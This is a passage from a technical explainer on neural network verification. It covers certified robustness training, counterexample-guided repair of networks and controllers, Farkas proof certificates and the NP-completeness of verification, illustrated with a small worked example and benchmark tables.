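With w = 4, this is −1.5 and L_ver is 1.701. The true worst-case loss of 0.974 lies between this upper bound and the 0.474 that PGD finds from x = 0. The slope of L_ver with respect to w is 0.409, so the update lowers w without needing an attack to find the failure. IBP also takes little computation. De Palma and colleagues put it at roughly two evaluations of the network, one with every weight replaced by its absolute value.

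### Why loose bounds cost accuracy

The property holds for any w below 3, but the interval bound is positive only for w below 1, because it combines unit outputs that no single input produces together. Training that relies on IBP alone to prove the property therefore has to reduce w much further than necessary.

| w | True lowest margin on [−1, 1] | Interval bound | Answer changes from A to B at |
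|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | x = 0.86 |
| 2.9 | 0.05 | −0.95 | x = 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | x = 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | x = 3.63 |

Suppose that all inputs above 1 belong to class B. With w = 2.9, the network is robust on the whole interval and misclassifies only inputs between 1 and 1.02. Because the IBP bound is loose, proving this robustness requires a smaller w. With w = 0.9, IBP can prove it, but the network misclassifies everything from 1 to 3.63.

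The bounds get looser with each layer of a deep network. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, call the result over-regularisation, meaning that training constrains the weights so strongly that the network performs poorly. Bounds are especially loose at the start of training, and Zhang and colleagues report that training with IBP alone often diverges. Developers therefore usually begin with ordinary training and raise ε gradually from zero. They also tend to use shallow networks with special starting weights to keep the bounds small.

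Training with tighter bounds has often worked less well than training with interval bound propagation (IBP). Zhang and colleagues found that training with linear relaxations, which bound each ReLU with straight lines, kept the weights too small at large radii and could slow training by a factor of hundreds. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the hidden layers and a tighter linear bound for the output. De Palma and colleagues attribute IBP's advantage to the shape of its loss, which is easier for gradient descent to minimise.

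Koller and colleagues use zonotopes, sets that keep track of which values depend on the same input. In the small network, a zonotope records that both hidden units depend on x, so for w = 4 and ε = 1 it gives a bound on the margin of −0.5, the exact minimum, compared with −1.5 for intervals. Koller and colleagues train the network to keep the zonotope around its outputs small, so that a fast verifier can prove robustness without splitting the problem into cases.

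### Mixing attacks and bounds

A strong verifier can prove robustness where IBP cannot. The linear bound from the section on verifiers proves the small network robust for any w below 3. Newer training methods therefore combine attacks with interval bounds, then leave the final proof to a verifier that uses branch and bound.

SABR applies IBP only to a small box around the adversarial example that PGD finds. Suppose PGD finds x = 1 in the small network and the box has a tenth of the full radius, so it covers the inputs from 0.8 to 1. The interval bound for this box is 1.4 − 0.5w, which is positive for any w below 2.8, so the network can keep a much larger weight than under full IBP. If PGD ends at −1 instead, the box does not contain the failure, so a low SABR loss does not prove the property.

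MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses,

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_adv is the loss that the attack finds and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP. For the small network with w = 4 and α = 0.1, an attack that ends at −1 gives a combined loss of 0.597. This is less than the true worst-case loss of 0.974, so the combined loss is not an upper bound. Its slope with respect to w is still about 0.04, however, so training continues to lower w even when the attack has failed.

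Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared these methods on the same seven-layer architecture. Earlier papers had usually reported one setting per method, often tuned by hand. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search of 300 trials per method for settings with the best combinations of standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and certified accuracy. They list two settings for each method and radius, and the table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the one with the higher certified accuracy.

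| Method | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At the smaller radius, SABR and MTL-IBP beat pure IBP by more than 8 points in certified accuracy and more than 10 points in standard accuracy. At the larger radius, all four methods reach about 35 percent certified accuracy, and the mixed methods gain only 3 to 4 points of standard accuracy over IBP. Results from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of up to half a point, so the difference between SABR and MTL-IBP in certified accuracy is too small to matter.

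These figures are probably too high for new images. To match common practice, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the test set. When they used held-out training images to choose settings instead, test results were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. Holding images back can also leave fewer for training, so the choice of settings may not explain the whole drop.

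### Certified accuracy in 2026

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which Kaulen built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, CNN-7 is the usual seven-layer network, and TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

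| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

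Across the six networks, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unsettled. It ran for 1,000 seconds on each of these, about 830 hours in total.

The unsettled images also make it hard to say which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04 and 72.62 percent, while the wide network's lies between 60.28 and 74.61 percent. The wide network could therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

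Longer time limits for verification may not be worth the computation. Kaulen and colleagues found that reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 did not change which settings offered the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. They argue that researchers should train networks that need less computation to verify instead of relying on longer time limits.

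Certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly improved since 2019, when Zhang and colleagues reached about 33 percent. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, reports 35.3 percent for an older IBP network checked with a more precise verifier. The best figure in the 2026 table is 35.49 percent. Standard accuracy has improved more, from about 46 percent for Zhang and colleagues' network to 57.19 percent.

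### Comparing the two kinds of training

The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 leaderboard sample reached 70.69 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the best certified accuracy. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the training methods, because AutoAttack gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy while certification gives a lower limit. The leading adversarially trained networks are also much deeper than those used in certified training, which are mostly shallow.

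*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, allows a fairer comparison because it evaluates both kinds of training on the same images with the same attacks. The table shows its results for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |

The network trained with PGD is 0.7 points more accurate under attack and may really be more robust. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so we know almost nothing about the network's true robust accuracy except that it is at most 98.97 percent. For the network trained with IBP, the two limits differ by only 0.01 points, or one test image in 10,000. A developer who needs a proof has to accept standard accuracy that is 0.6 points lower.

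The loss of standard accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-10. *CTBENCH* reports that IBP at 2/255 reaches 67.49 percent standard accuracy, 56.10 percent accuracy under attack and 55.99 percent certified accuracy. The proof again covers almost every image that the network classifies correctly under attack, but the network misclassifies nearly a third of unaltered images.

Certified training can also improve accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues report that, with shallower networks and longer training, pure IBP outperformed ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. On the 18-layer network at 24/255, combining N-FGSM with an interval bound prevented catastrophic overfitting. The resulting network withstood AutoAttack better than one trained with five-step PGD and took less time to train. These advantages depend on the settings, and stronger proofs often still come with lower accuracy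 under attack.

### Training for one property and verifying another

A network may do well on the property it was trained for and fail a different one that is also called robustness. The training methods above aim for the correct class, while Cordeiro and colleagues' definition of robustness without classes requires the output vector to change by no more than δ. Neither property implies the other. With w = 2, the small network correctly answers A for every input from −1 to 1, but its score for A ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so it violates the definition without classes for δ = 0.1. A network that always gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1 satisfies that definition for every δ but is wrong for all these inputs.

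The first property implies the second when δ is small. If no score changes by more than δ, the margin cannot change by more than 2δ, so the class stays correct as long as 2δ is less than the margin at the reference input. That margin is 1 for the small network, so any δ below 0.5 is small enough.

The radius may also differ between training and verification, sometimes on purpose. Kaulen and colleagues found that training with a larger ε than the one used for verification often increased certified accuracy while somewhat reducing standard accuracy.

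Training can also fit a network so closely to one verifier's bounds that another verifier does badly on it. Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST networks with IBP, then computed their verified error (the share of test images without a robustness proof) using IBP, CAP and CROWN. CAP and CROWN are linear relaxations that usually give tighter bounds than IBP.

| ε | Checked with IBP | Checked with CROWN | Checked with CAP |
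|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |

At ε = 0.3, IBP proves nearly 90 percent of the images robust, while CROWN proves only about 35 percent for the same network. A failed proof in this table is therefore weak evidence that the network is not robust. Kaulen and colleagues avoid the problem by trying IBP first, then CROWN-IBP and finally CROWN on the images that remain unproved.

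The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows how a developer can use the same property for training and verification. Casadio, Komendantskaya and two colleagues built it around two small text classifiers, one of which detects when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a machine. For each such question, they generated variants by changing characters, replacing words and rephrasing the whole sentence. They then converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers and found the smallest box that contains them all. During training, PGD searches these boxes for failures, and the verifier later has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box.

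## Repairing a network with a verifier's counterexamples

Developers often have a finished network that works well apart from the counterexamples a verifier has found. Training a new network takes time, the original data may no longer be available, and the new network may fail on different inputs. Repair instead changes the existing network's weights until it satisfies the property the verifier checked, while trying to preserve its behaviour elsewhere.

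### The repair loop

Boetius and colleagues analyse a popular procedure called counterexample-guided repair:

1. Run a verifier on the network and the property.
2. If the answer is UNSAT, stop.
3. If the answer is SAT, add the counterexample to a list.
4. Change the weights so that the network passes on every input in the list, then return to step 1.

The full repair problem has infinitely many conditions:

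minimise J(θ) subject to h(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every allowed x.

Here θ stands for the weights, and J(θ) is a quantity the developer wants to keep low, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. Step 4 solves an easier problem that imposes the condition only on the listed inputs. Weights that satisfy the condition on every listed input may still violate it elsewhere, perhaps on inputs that the original network got right.

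The guarantee therefore comes from the final UNSAT answer, not from the retraining. It covers only the exact weights that the verifier checked, so a developer who trains the network further or rounds its weights has to run the verifier again.

In the small network, suppose step 4 may again change only the weight w, which starts at 4. The property is local robustness with ε = 1. Step 4 must keep w as close to 4 as possible while producing a margin of at least 0.05 at each listed input.

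If the verifier returns the worst input, x = 1, the margin there is 1.5 − 0.5w, so w falls to 2.9. The property then holds on the whole interval, as the next section proves. If the verifier returns x = 0.9, the margin there is 1.45 − 0.4w, so w falls only to 3.5. This leaves h(1) = −0.25, and the network still fails for every x above about 0.917, so the loop must run again.

Repair is slowest when the verifier always returns the failing input closest to 0. The first input it returns is 6/7, and the weight falls in small steps to 3.86, 3.73, 3.60 and so on. After nine changes the weight reaches 2.92 and the property holds.

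Step 4 requires a margin of 0.05 so that the verifier doesn't keep returning the same counterexample. The margin at 6/7 is exactly zero, so if step 4 required only h ≥ 0, it would leave the weight at 4 and the verifier could return 6/7 forever. A required margin also protects against rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that counterexamples very close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on numerical details of how a computer runs the network. Boetius and colleagues required a margin of 0.0001 when repairing networks.

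Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement has a similar name but changes the verifier's simplified model and leaves the network alone.

### Training on the counterexamples

The simplest way to carry out step 4 is to add the counterexamples, paired with the correct outputs, to the training data and continue training. Boetius and colleagues trace this approach to Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper.

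Training only on the failing inputs can make the network less accurate on others. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It correctly classified 93.6 percent of ordinary photographs from nine ImageNet classes, but only 18.6 percent of 752 unaltered photographs that modern classifiers commonly get wrong. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small new dataset, eventually made it classify all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 13.4 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on the settings. A version that penalised large changes and stopped early avoided this drop, but the network still misclassified about four fifths of the 752.

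Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, keep the original training data and add a penalty for each counterexample that remains:

L(θ) + μ₁·max(0, −h(x₁; θ)) + μ₂·max(0, −h(x₂; θ)) + …

L is the original training loss, and keeping it in the sum discourages changes that hurt performance on ordinary data. Each counterexample adds a penalty, which is zero once the network passes on that input. The penalty's weight μ starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to remove the counterexample. For the small network at x = 1, the weighted penalty starts at 0.5, then rises to 1 and then 2 if w does not change.

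Their tool searches for counterexamples with a fast optimiser and calls a verifier only when the optimiser finds none. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training resumes.

The researchers compared *SpecRepair* with three other tools. nRepair leaves the original network unchanged and sends violating inputs to a modified copy. DL2 builds the property into the training loss but gives no guarantee, so they checked its results with a verifier. Minimal modification, the third tool, is left out of the table and described in the next subsection. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 cases each required robustness around one image at ε = 0.03. Most ACAS Xu cases concerned Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score.

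| Networks | Tool | Cases repaired | Median accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% |
| ACAS Xu | nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% |
| ACAS Xu | DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% |
| MNIST (97.8% before repair) | SpecRepair | 100 of 100 | 96.0% |
| MNIST | nRepair | 84 of 100 | 97.3% |
| MNIST | DL2 | 10 of 100 | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (58.6% before repair) | SpecRepair | 88 of 100 | 69.6% |
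| CIFAR-10 | DL2 | 100 of 100 | 61.8% |

The ACAS Xu training data is not public, so accuracy there means how often the repaired network gives the same advice as the original on sampled inputs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose after repair, presumably because the original network could still improve with more training.

Repairing more images at once reduced accuracy further. On MNIST, *SpecRepair* lowered median accuracy from 97.8 to 96.0 percent when it repaired one image, and to 93.1 percent when it repaired ten together. nRepair failed in all ten attempts to repair ten images together.

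The ACAS Xu median does not show one strange result, in which a successfully repaired network gave the same advice as the original on only 14.5 percent of inputs, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Boetius and colleagues got the same 14.5 percent when they repeated the repair with the same optimiser, but 99.5 percent when a verifier supplied the counterexamples. Both repaired networks satisfy the property, so a developer has to check accuracy separately.

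Some repair methods use no verifier and offer no proof. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that changing one layer of an MNIST network raised its accuracy under PGD attacks from 3.5 to 65.8 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 97.6 percent.

### Solving for the new weights

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Katz and colleagues (2020) treat the network's weights as unknowns and use a verifier to look for the smallest change that makes the network pass on the listed inputs. A small change to the weights can still affect many outputs, and the method doesn't use the training data.

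It is also very slow. In Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' tests, it reached the three-hour limit on every ACAS Xu case. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it could repair only three points on an ACAS Xu network after a few days.

Some weights are much easier to solve for than others. For a fixed input, the small network's margin is linear in the output weight w, so finding the new value takes one line of algebra. Changing a weight inside a hidden unit is harder. The second hidden unit computes ReLU(v·x − 0.5), with v = 1 originally. Lowering v lowers the unit's output, but it also moves the point where the unit becomes active, x = 0.5/v. In a deep network, changing one weight can switch many later units on or off.

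Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which units are active and stays fixed. The other computes the values, and repair changes only one of its layers. For any fixed input, the output is then linear in that layer's weights, so linear programming can find the smallest change to the layer that fixes the counterexamples, or prove that none exists.

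The same idea can repair a whole region at once. The points where units switch on or off stay in place, so the network remains linear inside each of its original regions. A linear function is positive throughout a bounded region with flat sides if it is positive at every corner, so the program only has to check the corners.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the small network's regions have corners at −1, 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 belongs to two regions. With two copies of v, the margin to the right of 0.5 is h = 3 + 0.5x − 4vx. Requiring a margin of at least 0.05 at every corner gives v = 0.8625. The margins are then 0.5 at −1, 1.25 just left of 0.5, 1.525 just right of it, and 0.05 at 1. All are positive, so the property holds on the whole interval, and no loop was needed. The margin jumps at 0.5, so the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, whose output never jumps.

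This method also achieved 100 percent accuracy on the 752 difficult photographs, in eight and a half minutes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points, about a third of the loss from fine-tuning. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and report the result for the one with the smallest loss. They used the linear program to prove that no repair was possible for two of the others.

Fine-tuning did better in a test on foggy digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur took 100 pairs of images, each a clear MNIST digit and a foggy version of it, and required the network to classify every mixture of the two images correctly.

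| Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Covers every mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, layer 2 | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | yes |
| Fine-tuning, good settings | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | no |
| Fine-tuning, bad settings | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | no |

With good settings, fine-tuning lost only slightly more accuracy on clear digits than the linear program did, and gained much more on foggy ones. But the linear program has no training settings to tune, and its result covers the infinitely many mixtures between the two images in each pair.

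The main limit is the number of input dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could list all the corners only for lines and two-dimensional regions, while the ACAS Xu properties cover five inputs. For the network that violates Property 8, they repaired ten two-dimensional slices, which took 21 seconds. The repaired network was still right on all 5,466 test points where the original had been right. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices, but it still violated Property 8 on the other 290. Fine-tuning left 216 counterexamples but made the network wrong on 650 points where it had been right.

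Other methods avoid listing corners by working with bounds on the hidden units. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a simple method of this kind, which minimizes the total change to the last layer. In its example, two hidden values lie between 0 and 14, and the output 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ must not be negative. The worst combination, h₁ = h₂ = 14, gives −1.8. Adding 9/140 to each weight raises this to exactly zero, so no combination within the bounds gives a negative output. If no real input produces 14 for both values at once, the change is larger than necessary.

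### Whether the loop ends

If the loop stops, its result is as good as possible. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a short argument. The last step 4 found the best weights for a finite list of conditions, and the verifier then showed that these weights satisfy all the others too. Extra conditions can only make the best achievable J worse, so no weights that satisfy the whole property can do better. (If step 4 finds only a local optimum, the result is also a local optimum.)

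Whether the loop stops depends on the model and on which counterexamples the verifier returns. A most-violating counterexample is an allowed input with the lowest margin, such as x = 1 for the small network. Boetius and colleagues call a verifier optimal if it always returns a most-violating counterexample, and early-exit if it returns the first counterexample it finds.

| Model and allowed inputs | Verifier | Does the loop always end? |
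|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | optimal | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, box | optimal | yes |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | optimal | no |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | optimal | unknown |
| Any model | early-exit | no |

For linear models, the lowest margin always occurs at a corner of the allowed region. There are finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one already on the list. Step 4 has ensured that the network passes there, and if it passes at its worst input, it passes everywhere. The same argument works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron with a box of allowed inputs, because its output only rises or only falls as each input increases. When several inputs tie for the lowest margin, the verifier must return a corner, which is easy to arrange.

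This also led to a more successful way to repair linear models. If the worst input is always a corner, a solver can impose the condition at every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues tried this on linear models that predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. With a maximum permitted error of 100 positions, their method repaired 72 percent of the models, compared with 58 percent for *SpecRepair* and 30 percent for a tool that adds counterexamples to the training data.

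Networks can have their lowest margin anywhere inside the region, and the worst input can move whenever the weights change. With unbounded inputs, the loop can chase it forever. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, the network has a single adjustable number θ and must satisfy

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x,

while J(θ) = ReLU(−θ) should be as small as possible. Suppose that the loop starts at θ = 0 and the verifier returns x = 0, which is one of the worst inputs. Step 4 can fix this by raising θ to 1, which keeps J at zero. The verifier then returns x = 1, step 4 raises θ to 2, and so on. The solution is θ = −1, which satisfies the condition for every x, but the loop keeps moving away from it.

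With an early-exit verifier, the loop can run forever even for a linear model on a bounded region. In Boetius and colleagues' example, the output θ − x must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1, and θ should stay as close to zero as possible, so the solution is θ = 1. If the loop starts from θ = 0, an optimal verifier returns x = 1, and the loop finishes after one change.

An early-exit verifier might return x = 1/6 instead, and step 4 would then set θ to 1/6. The next counterexamples might be 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, following the formula 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each is a genuine counterexample because it is larger than the current θ. But θ approaches 1/2 without passing it, so every x above 1/2 continues to fail.

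Requiring a margin prevents this. If θ must exceed every listed input by 0.05, each round raises it by more than 0.05, and the loop ends after at most 20 rounds regardless of which counterexamples the verifier returns.

The same reasoning applies to ReLU networks if both the weights and the inputs are bounded, because there is then a limit L on how quickly the margin can change with the input. Every listed input has a margin of at least 0.05 and each new counterexample has a margin of at most zero, so the counterexample is at least 0.05/L away from every listed input. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points this far apart, so the loop must end. If the network has many input variables, the number of such points can be far too large for this guarantee to be useful in practice. The loop may also end because no permitted weights achieve the required margin at every listed input.

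Limited precision also guarantees that repair eventually ends, in principle, because a computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights and each counterexample permanently rules out the current one. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) shows that precision also affects how hard repair is in theory. He considers whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy a property. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that ask whether some choice (here, the weights) works against every response (here, an input). With continuous weights, Wurm can only place the problem in ∃∀ℝ, a corresponding class for real numbers, because the unknown weights multiply one another. Repair tools usually search continuous weights and then round them, which Wurm describes as changing the problem.

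These arguments do not answer Boetius and colleagues' open question, which concerns real-valued weights and no required margin. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) still cited Boetius and colleagues' paper for the point that repair by fine-tuning is not guaranteed to terminate.

### Worst counterexamples and fast ones

Early-exit verifiers work well in practice, despite the theory. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated Property 2, and an MNIST network for 50 groups of 25 training images. They ran the same verifier in both modes and used *SpecRepair*'s penalties for step 4.

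| Networks | Repaired with optimal verifier | Repaired with early-exit verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 28 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| MNIST | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but finding the worst input took so long that the early-exit verifier was faster in most cases. On two sets of smaller networks, the two verifiers usually finished within 30 seconds of each other. Repairs failed because they hit a time limit or because step 4 could not remove a counterexample, not because the loop went through an unusually large number of rounds.

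The choice of verifier hardly affected accuracy. The MNIST network's test accuracy was 97 percent before repair, and the median after repair was 97.4 percent with the optimal verifier and 97.5 percent with the early-exit verifier. However, each repair guaranteed robustness for only 25 images, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that properties of this size have no practical relevance.

Attacks can make repair even faster. In another MNIST experiment, the loop searched for counterexamples using PGD with ten random starts and ran the early-exit verifier only when PGD found no more. This was the fastest method in 70 percent of cases, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26 percent. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations, so it could reduce both the number of rounds and the time each took. The verifier often found further counterexamples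 when PGD no longer could.

PGD generally found no counterexamples for the ACAS Xu networks. A different optimiser found them about ten times as fast as the verifier, but repair as a whole sped up much less. Using the optimiser sometimes led to more repair rounds, and the final proof sometimes took longer.

### Repairing controllers

A controller repeatedly chooses actions, such as how hard a car should brake, and its mistakes may not show until several steps later. If a car is already too close to an obstacle, changing its last action will not prevent a crash, so the repair has to change an earlier one.

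Kresse and colleagues adapted the repair loop to this problem with ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide possible situations into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. At each step, a verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. If this set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for other actions that would avoid it, moving back one step at a time until it finds some. A solver then chooses one action per cell so that the choices satisfy all the conditions collected so far, and the verifier resumes from the first step that the change affects.

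If the set of reachable states eventually stops growing and contains no unsafe state, it is a safety certificate for all future time. Kresse and colleagues prove that the loop always ends, though it may end with the answer "unknown", if there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps and the solver finds a joint choice of actions whenever one exists.

ReachECO was tested on five controllers that keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead. When it was given the states that make a crash unavoidable, it repaired and verified all five in about 2 seconds each and changed 8.2 percent of the controller's behaviour on average. With the same information, a loop that fine-tuned the controllers on the verifier's counterexamples also produced verified controllers, but it took about 25 seconds and changed 96.9 percent.

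In another test, a car had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs had almost never visited. The verifier overestimates which states the car can reach, so the original controller may already have been safe, or these cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed.

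## What it takes to prove that no failing input exists

A repair loop succeeds when the verifier returns UNSAT. This result is much harder to check than a counterexample because it requires an argument that covers every allowed input.

The repaired network from the previous section is small enough for a proof by hand. Its margin is

h(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 2.9·ReLU(x − 0.5),

and the property requires a positive margin for every x from −1 to 1. The first hidden unit is active on this whole interval, which leaves two cases:

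- If the second unit is inactive, h = 1 + 0.5x. Since x is at least −1, the margin is at least 0.5.
- If the second unit is active, h = 2.45 − 2.4x. Since x is at most 1, the margin is at least 0.05.

Every allowed input belongs to one of these cases, so the property holds.

### Why "unknown" is a third answer

Without the case split, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −0.95 on this margin. A verifier that relies on this bound cannot prove the property, and it cannot refute it because no counterexample exists, so it must return "unknown".

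Without a search for counterexamples, the same verifier would also return "unknown" for the original network, which does fail. Developers may reject a good network if they treat "unknown" as "violated", or accept a bad one if they treat it as "proved".

The sensible response is to try a more precise method, such as linear bounds, which prove this property without a case split. A complete verifier could also settle the query by splitting it into cases, but on a large network it may run out of time, which leaves the property undecided, just as an "unknown" result does.

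### A certificate for each case

Proofs for real networks can have hundreds of thousands of steps, so a program has to check them. Farkas's lemma makes this possible because if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces an obvious contradiction. The weights are called a Farkas certificate.

The table shows a certificate for the active case of the repaired network. As before, r₁ and r₂ are the outputs of the two hidden units. The last constraint is the negated property, h ≤ 0.

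| Constraint | Reason | Weight | Constraint × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| h − 0.5 − 0.5r₁ + 2.9r₂ = 0 | formula for the margin | 1 | h − 0.5 − 0.5r₁ + 2.9r₂ |
| r₁ − x − 1 ≥ 0 | a ReLU's output is never below its input | 0.5 | 0.5r₁ − 0.5x − 0.5 |
| x − 0.5 − r₂ = 0 | second unit active | 2.9 | 2.9x − 1.45 − 2.9r₂ |
| 1 − x ≥ 0 | allowed inputs | 2.4 | 2.4 − 2.4x |
| −h ≥ 0 | negated property | 1 | −h |

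If an input satisfied all five constraints, every entry in the last column would be at least zero, and so would their sum. But the variables cancel and the sum is −0.05, so no input can satisfy all five.

With the original weight of 4, the same calculation uses 4 and 3.5 in place of 2.9 and 2.4, and the sum is +0.5, which is not a contradiction. No other way of weighting the constraints would give a contradiction either, because x = 1 satisfies all of them.

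The inactive case has a shorter certificate. Here r₂ = 0 and r₁ ≥ 0, and with weights of 2.9 and 0.5 they combine with the first and last rows to give −0.5. This certificate does not use the limits on x, so the network outputs A for any input that leaves the second unit inactive.

The two certificates form a proof tree. Its root is the whole query, the split on the second unit creates two branches, and each branch ends in a leaf with its own certificate. A checker confirms that each split covers both states of a unit and that the sum at every leaf is a contradiction. The checker needs only multiplication and addition, since the verifier has already found the splits and the weights.

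### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a failing input is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, which here is a failing input. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP. Katz and colleagues published this result with Reluplex in 2017. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer.

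The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". It asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, that encodes such puzzles in networks with one hidden layer and two outputs. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One way to build such a network is as follows:

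- For each clause, a hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − t), where t adds up the clause's terms and "not c" counts as 1 − c. With inputs of 0 and 1, the unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is false.
- For each variable x, two hidden units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). The result is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these results.

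An input satisfies the query, and so solves the puzzle, if it makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

The second output excludes answers in which a variable is only partly true. For example, no true-or-false values of a and b satisfy all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". (These have two terms each to keep the example short.) With a = b = 0.5, however, t is 1 for every clause and the first output is 1. The second output is also 1, so the query rejects this input.

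A verifier that settled every query quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no program can do this, but nobody has proved it.

The result also affects how long proofs have to be. Every false property has a short refutation, namely a failing input. But unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check, some true properties have no short proof in any format. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but this is also unproven.

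NP-completeness concerns how hard the worst queries become as networks grow, so a developer cannot use it to predict how long a particular query will take. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers answered all 100 correctly in 2026.

Difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many units could be either active or inactive. It can even depend on how someone writes the network down. In the repaired network, 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) can be replaced with

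0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x),

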